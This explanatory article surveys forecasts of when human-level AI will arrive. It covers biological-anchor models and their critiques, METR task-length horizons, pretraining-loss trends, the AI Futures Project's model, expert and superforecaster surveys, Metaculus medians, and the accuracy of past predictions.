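Computing has proved much more informative than wattage. Model performance has improved fairly regularly with the amount of computing used in training, which is good evidence that Cotra chose a sensible thing to measure. But this pattern doesn't show how much computing human-level AI would need. Estimates of the brain's computing were supposed to supply that number, and Yudkowsky's objection to using them this way is still strong.

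He also thought that if deep learning would need until the 2050s to reach human-level AI, researchers would probably find a better method before then. He therefore expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra's median, either because deep learning worked quickly or because a new method replaced it.

In *Biological Anchors External Review*, Jennifer Lin questioned whether the evolution anchor can serve as an upper limit. Even with enough computing to rerun evolution until intelligence appeared, someone would first have to specify a range of designs that is small enough to search and includes one capable of general intelligence, and nobody knows how to do that. Lin also doubted that the network designs of 2022 would scale to AGI.

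### What the model got right and wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compared the model with later events, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox. Crox checked Cotra's forecast and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, which added AI's contribution to its own development and moved the median to 2043. Both forecasts predicted spending and chip prices quite well. Their smaller error was not accounting for companies training models for longer. Their serious error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimated that algorithms had become about three times as efficient every year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected a gain of about 30%.

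Effective training compute, which combines gains in hardware and algorithms, was forecast to grow 3.6-fold a year but grew about 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. When Crox put the measured growth into Davidson's model, the predicted date for AGI moved to 2030.

Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one 2020 paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained successive image-recognition systems to match AlexNet, a program from 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less computing, a halving about every 16 months. She suspected that progress would be slower on a broader and less measurable goal, so she lengthened the halving time. Alexander thinks she should have shortened it, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few savings left to find, while researchers at the frontier still had plenty. Even without her adjustment,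 a 16-month halving time is an improvement of only about 70% a year, far below the rate Epoch AI measured.

Cotra had warned that this was the part of the model she had researched least. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted the warning at the time, though his main complaint was that the forecast depended on Moore's law continuing. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed that the model used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, when it should have allowed for a range. This made the forecast overconfident and helps explain why it gave early dates so little probability.

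Fast growth also reduces the effect of errors about the brain on the forecast date. If the training requirement is wrong by a factor of ten thousand, the date moves by about four years at the measured growth rate of 10.7-fold per year, compared with 22 years for a forecast based on chip prices alone. The shift stays this small only while spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. Once spending levels off, every factor of ten takes longer and the choice of anchor matters more.

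Alexander concluded that Cotra's method had mostly worked, and that the strange anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancelled out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, disagrees. Most of the computing in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, which have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to design a mind. The reply argues that a method that gives such a number 10% of the weight is no longer tied to the question it is meant to answer, and that another bad number erring in the opposite direction doesn't fix this. Rough estimates work when every guess is nearly right. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two will typically give an answer within a factor of five, but one guess with no basis can ruin the result.

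The reply also disputes Alexander's view that no new paradigm had appeared. Test-time compute let models improve without the usual increase in training. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training for long. Whether test-time compute counts as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind is partly a matter of judgment, but Cotra's model did not include it.

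The corrected date of 2030 doesn't yet support the anchors, because Crox obtained it after the growth figures were known and it agrees with what many forecasters already believed. It will become evidence for the anchors only if transformative AI arrives when training reaches the predicted scale. Alexander also argues that the shortest horizon is already ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people seconds and still aren't AGI. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback in training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Developers trained language models mostly to predict the next word, and those models can now do work that takes people hours, which is some evidence for the anchors that require less computing.

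Cotra had moved in this direction herself. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her timelines had shortened because she was more optimistic about training on short tasks, progress had surprised her, and she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative. By 2026 she was working at METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026), published that March, said that her January forecasts for software engineering "already feel much too conservative". She had based those forecasts on METR's measurements, which do not rely on estimates of the brain's computing.

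## How do forecasters extrapolate from what AI systems can do?

Many forecasters now take the trend in AI systems' performance and extend it to a chosen level of ability. One widely used measure is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. The non-profit METR has found that for software tasks this length has doubled about every four months since 2023. Forecasters disagree about how long the tasks must become before AI counts as human-level.

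A trend in performance can be tested against every new model, which gives it a clear advantage over an estimate of how much computing the brain does. But most benchmarks are poorly suited to long forecasts. A score can't rise above 100%, and *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that nobody can forecast the scores of AIs many years ahead because nobody has built tests hard enough to challenge them. METR avoids this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time they take people to complete, which has no upper limit.

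### From task lengths to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses estimates.
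2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. Researchers fit a logistic curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.
5. They plot the horizons of many models against their release dates and fit a trend.

The curve in the third step can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

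Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives a length of h/4<sup>1/β</sup>, so if β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so newer models can do longer tasks, but the relative gap between the lengths they manage half the time and those they manage reliably hasn't closed.

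A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks, and the last from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

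| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

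The first five figures predate METR's March 2026 correction. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours.

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. By October, its estimate for the trend since 2023 was 129 days. The doubling time also depends on which tasks are used. METR's previous set of 170 tasks had given 165 days for the trend since 2023.

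An increase from eight-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, about a year's work for one person, is 250-fold, or almost exactly eight doublings. That would take 32 months if each doubling takes four months, and 56 months if each takes seven. The starting point is also uncertain. The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than 14 months even at the faster pace.

### Growth in computing and better algorithms

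Extrapolating a trend over time assumes that whatever has been driving progress will continue at the same rate. Some forecasters therefore relate ability to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

Dividing Crox's figure of 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute by Epoch AI's threefold gain from algorithms implies that training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year. If spending levelled off, training compute would grow only as fast as cheaper chips allowed, by about 49% a year. Effective compute would then grow about 4.5-fold a year, and a gain that used to take four months would take a little over six. Even that rate is optimistic, because it assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace although researchers would have less computing for experiments than if spending had kept rising.

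Measured AI ability hasn't risen at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not trained models for such tight conditions.

Frontier progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, roughly doubled in speed in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist attributes this speedup to OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025. If each company got a one-time boost from learning to train reasoning models, the two speedups would not be evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

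*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* questions whether such speeds mean much. A rise from 130 to 145 on an index may not be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. Researchers also design benchmarks around tasks that current models do poorly, so a bend that appears in both the index and the time horizons may come from a flaw they share.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

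Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require a set of tasks. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>

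A perfect predictor would score zero. One that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from this training in prediction. He published the log-perplexity of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell at a rate of 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose at a rate of about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. The estimated speed-up depends on the fit, and METR's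 range is roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The bend could be a one-time recovery. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the delayed gains all at once. This fits the earlier part of the chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He also notes that the code sample was small, and that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If gw is right, the steep decline should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

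Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less marked, perhaps partly because its loss had not levelled off beforehand. Kaplan (2026) published the loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that loss does not cover reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among models with published weights, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the ability of the best open models overall.

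The recent bend in OpenAI's loss does not appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in METR's own index. Three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so benchmark scores can rise when loss barely moves and need not jump when loss falls quickly. A more basic difficulty in using loss to date human-level AI is that nobody knows what log-perplexity such a system would have. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

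### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, combines several of these trends in one model. The model's first milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is narrower than human-level AI, and the group uses a separate part of the model to estimate how long it would then take to get AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

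The original version set the requirement with time horizons. Each forecaster chose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, estimated how much effective compute would produce it, and projected when a company would have that much. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much this method depends on judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, based partly on METR's new figures. At that pace, the cut in the required horizon removed about six months, or 1.6 doublings.

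Forecasters also have to judge whether each doubling will come faster than the last. An agent that can manage a year-long project may need few new skills to manage a ten-year one, so the horizon could start to grow faster than exponentially. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, eight doublings would take about 23 months instead of 32, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. A small disagreement about the shape of the curve can therefore matter more to a forecast than careful measurement of its current slope.

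In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead called these "huge weaknesses" and said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the requirement and prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI provides no speedup, so they extrapolate the amount by which uplift exceeds 1.

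In the simple version, Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today and at 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at his estimate of five months each. Evidence about today's uplift varies widely, and the table shows how much the forecast changes with that number if the other two inputs stay the same.

| Basis for today's uplift | Uplift | Doublings needed | Months needed |
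|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the range in a METR study of programmers | 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | 4.2 | 21 |
| Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 4 | 2.7 | 13 |

METR thought its study understated AI's effect on programmers, because those who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The Anthropic staff probably overstated it. Their answers had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 had doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened that doubling time to 3.5 months because one Anthropic model had been ahead of the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt that progress was slower.

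The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder, then use that relationship to estimate the ability required. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

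Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Each author also weights the methods and then adjusts the result. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the combined model too confident and lowered its probabilities by about ten percentage points. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

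### How well do the tasks represent work?

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The professionals it timed also start each task without prior context, so an eight-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in a day than to what someone who knows the project could do. A single horizon therefore can't mark the arrival of human-level AI unless the forecaster also specifies which work it must cover and how reliably AI must do that work.

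Each doubling of the time a task takes people may not make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moved through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which may have made the trend since 2023 look steeper than the underlying progress. Beyond 30 minutes, the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is close to the one METR assumes, so this is less of a problem for newer models.

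Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans seem to affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis handled these errors. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better professionals, but this possible bias remains untested.

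The method is also running out of difficult tasks. By January 2026 METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Metavert reports that reviewers who checked runs on tasks longer than eight hours rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate. METR titled its November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding in the rest of the title that they are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

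A computer can check the answers to most of the original tasks, and developers can use the same kind of checking to train models by reinforcement learning. The benchmark may therefore measure the skills at which AI improves fastest. METR's update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

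Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google released on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, AI systems would reach any given horizon five doublings later, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months, with no change in the pace of progress. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would also mean slower progress. But some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. If more than a fifth were, no system could reach 80% on the whole set.

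Results on paid freelance work are more favourable. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%. This is strong evidence that recent gains are not limited to tidy programming tests.

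The score on freelance projects is harder to turn into a date. It doubled four times in 13 months, but two more doublings would take it past 100%. Freelance projects are also easier to automate than most jobs, because the client has already decided what to ask for and written it down. An employee often has to work out what needs doing, using knowledge of the organisation that nobody has written down.

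## What dates do forecasters give, and why do they differ?

As of late 2026, forecasts for human-level AI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to well after 2050. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is no longer extreme, and some people expect comparable systems sooner. Some of the spread comes from forecasters dating different events under different assumptions. The rest is real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

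The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The most distant dates come from surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed its panel in April and May 2026.

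Metaculus forecasters mostly give dates in between. They answer two questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project's new dates are a little too early (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median | Range |
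|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | January 2026 | AGI that everyone accepts as such | 2029 | None given |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, with no deliberate slowdown | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | None given | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
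| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | After 2027 | Would be surprised by nothing close by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | 26 October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: four tests of conversation, reasoning, mathematics and an Atari game | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus | Early December 2026 | "General" AI: a two-hour Turing test, exam questions, programming and assembling a model car | April 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 (in late October) |
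| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century | 2039 to 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens this century | None given |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
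| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | 10% chance by 2037 |

For Metaculus and the panel of experts, the range runs from the date with a 25% chance to the date with a 75% chance.

Mowshowitz differs from the AI Futures Project by perhaps a year. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at "not so far under 50%". The researcher Ege Erdil disagrees far more, arguing for a wait of several decades, according to Epoch AI's review of forecasts of AI progress in 2025.

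Kurzweil's date is close to the Metaculus median for "general" AI and a decade before the experts' range begins. But he now expects a machine with expertise in every field, which is much more than the Metaculus question requires, so someone who agreed with the Metaculus median could still think Kurzweil far too optimistic.

### Different events

The AI Futures Project says an AI company has a superhuman AI researcher when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system might be useless at other work, such as running a hospital. The group's broader milestone, AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, is much closer to what most people mean by human-level AI.

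The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI resembles that broader milestone. The system must be on sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A laboratory could have a system this capable well before anyone sold it at that price.

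Even so, the commercial conditions can't plausibly account for the whole gap. The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. Lifland and colleagues gave their broader milestone a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted by AI models and revised by researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also concluded that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often predict very different dates.

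Strictly, the panel's question is whether and when more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, so each panelist is forecasting the others' opinions as well as the technology. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out an error connected with one such question in an earlier wave.

The experts expect a lot from AI even though they give a late date for AGI on this definition. On average they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did, including an 11% chance that it will matter about as much as the rise of humans. Most of them evidently think AI can transform a great deal without beating strong professionals in every office job.

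### Conditions attached to the dates

The years 2050 and 2047 are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065 (three quarters of 80%), so it reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel's forecast seem seven or eight years earlier than it was.

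The AI Futures Project's condition has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows development, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past the end of that year. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The forecaster could call a 2027 arrival likely with the condition and unlikely without it. The condition matters to the group's members because they are calling for such a slowdown.

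Metaculus asks for the date without conditions, so its forecasters have to allow for wars, regulation and a collapse in funding. They list all three among the factors that could change the date.

### Every task or every job

Grace and colleagues asked about nearly the same event in two ways. They asked one group of respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which they called high-level machine intelligence. They asked another group when machines could do the same for every occupation, which they called full automation of labour. Both questions were about when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the machines.

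A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Yet the medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs. The gap has exceeded sixty years in every round:

| Survey | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the job question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has been thinking about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone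 picturing "tasks" in general.

The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The others gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports from the raw answers that, for every task, the median person in the first group gave a 50% chance within 20 years. The median person in the second group gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40 years. The survey assigned respondents to the groups at random, so knowledge and temperament do not explain this difference.

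Adamczewski thinks the two wordings should be combined, since they describe much the same event and the earlier date has received far more publicity. His version gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. It also uses the median respondent instead of the average one, which changes the result a lot. He has very little confidence that this is an improvement, so 2073 should not be treated as the researchers' true opinion any more than 2047 should.

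He prefers not to report a single year because the researchers disagree so widely. The middle half of them gave chances between 1% and 60% that machines could do all tasks or jobs by 2048. Opinion on jobs was polarised, with one cluster of researchers almost certain that full automation would come by 2100 and another almost certain that it wouldn't.

The researchers' headline forecast is also only loosely connected to their forecasts for particular tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. The dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their detailed expectations.

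### Later surveys

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still used the 2023 survey as the latest large survey of when human-level AI might arrive. Its answers are now three years old. Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, a larger group than Grace's, but that survey was designed to study attitudes to a range of issues.

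Smaller surveys give very different dates depending on who takes part. People who entered a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is 17 years earlier than the date researchers gave in 2023 for all tasks, including physical ones. The contest's milestone is easier to reach because it leaves out physical work, but people who choose to enter a contest on AI progress are also more likely to think AI is moving fast.

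The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of the 111 people surveyed expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. These dates are earlier than those from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Newer information can't explain the difference, because the survey took place at the end of April 2026, while the panel was answering its questions. However, respondents could apply the loose phrase "AGI-like" to systems already on sale, while the panel had to consider every office job.

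In all three of Grace's surveys, AI researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave significantly earlier forecasts than those who took it in North America for when machines would be able to do every task.

It is unclear whose forecasts to believe. AI researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues warn that these researchers are not experts in forecasting. Superforecasters have a better general record, but Todd found that they underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did over the 18 months to October 2026.

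### Before and after the autumn of 2026

Some of the panel's forecasts were becoming outdated before the Forecasting Research Institute finished polling on 11 May 2026. Panelists predicted the length of the longest software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when polling began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

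Other forecasters have since changed their minds abruptly. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their dates "haven't changed much". Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the rest of the group, then put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Less than three months later, all the group's forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was a METR report on how much AI was already speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

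Mowshowitz thinks these revisions go in the right direction, though he worries that some people are overreacting. He argues that many forecasters should have made much of this revision months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their own development was going. If he is right, part of the November change was a late response to evidence forecasters already had. Agreement among people who revised their dates after reading the same report is also weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached those dates separately.

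The institute's panel might now give earlier dates too, but perhaps only slightly earlier. Panelists rated how important AI would be in 2040 on a ten-point scale, then answered the same question again after nine months of rapid progress. The second time, 74% of them stayed within one point of their first answer.

### The Metaculus median's round trip

Matthew Barnett (2020) wrote the Metaculus question on "general" AI, which about 1,900 people have answered. In February 2025, the median forecast was April 2030. It moved three and a half years later in eight months, then returned to April 2030 over the following fourteen months. The March 2026 figure below comes from Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the question page.

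| Date of forecast | Median for "general" AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years 2 months |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6 years 6 months |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | 4 years |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | 3 years 4 months |

The median's change of three and a half years was within the uncertainty the forecasters had already stated. In February 2025 their range ran from October 2026 to April 2038, and the later median of October 2033 was well inside it. Some of the change may also reflect new forecasters, because several hundred people joined over the period.

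For the median to return to April 2030, forecasters must have become considerably more optimistic about the years still to come. The original forecast gave a 25% chance that "general" AI would arrive by October 2026, and it didn't. Someone who held that forecast and learned nothing else would have to rule out the dates that had passed and scale up the probability of later ones. The new median would be the date by which the original forecast gave a 62.5% chance, around 2033 or 2034. Part of the drift during 2025 could therefore have come from time passing.

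The median is still too unstable for a change of a few months to mean much. In the six weeks after 26 October 2026, it moved earlier by almost seven months. The gap between the median and Kurzweil's earlier date shrank from four years in October 2025 to a few months in December 2026.

The forecast for "weakly general" AI followed a different pattern. In December 2024 the date was October 2026. It moved to February 2027 by June 2025 and to August 2027 by October 2025, so for most of a year the event stayed about twenty months away. The date then hardly changed, and Metaculus's figures of 26 October 2026 put it at September 2027. Over that last year, the gap between the two milestones shrank from about six years to three because forecasters expected the harder one sooner.

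Another Metaculus question asks how long superintelligence will take to follow "weakly general" AI. In late October the median answer was 28 months. Counted from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general" AI, which must be able to assemble a model Ferrari. The comparison is rough, because medians from separate questions don't strictly add up and only 357 people had answered this one. But the order is possible, since a machine could surpass people at all intellectual work while robots still struggled with small parts.

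## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Most of the best-known early forecasts of human-level AI gave dates that were decades too soon. In recent years, forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI would improve. Ray Kurzweil counts 86% of the predictions for 2009 in one of his books as correct or nearly so, while two groups of volunteers who checked them put the figure at 42% and 30%.

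### Dates that came and went

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. They had recently written a program that proved theorems in logic, and chess seemed close. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon went further and predicted that machines would be able to do any work that people do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in his 1967 book *Computation* that researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built before 2000.

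Simon's predicted date was 1985, and Minsky's fell in the 1990s if a generation is 25 or 30 years. No machine of that time could do more than a small fraction of what people can do. These forecasters knew the field as well as anyone, so ignorance of the research doesn't explain their mistakes.

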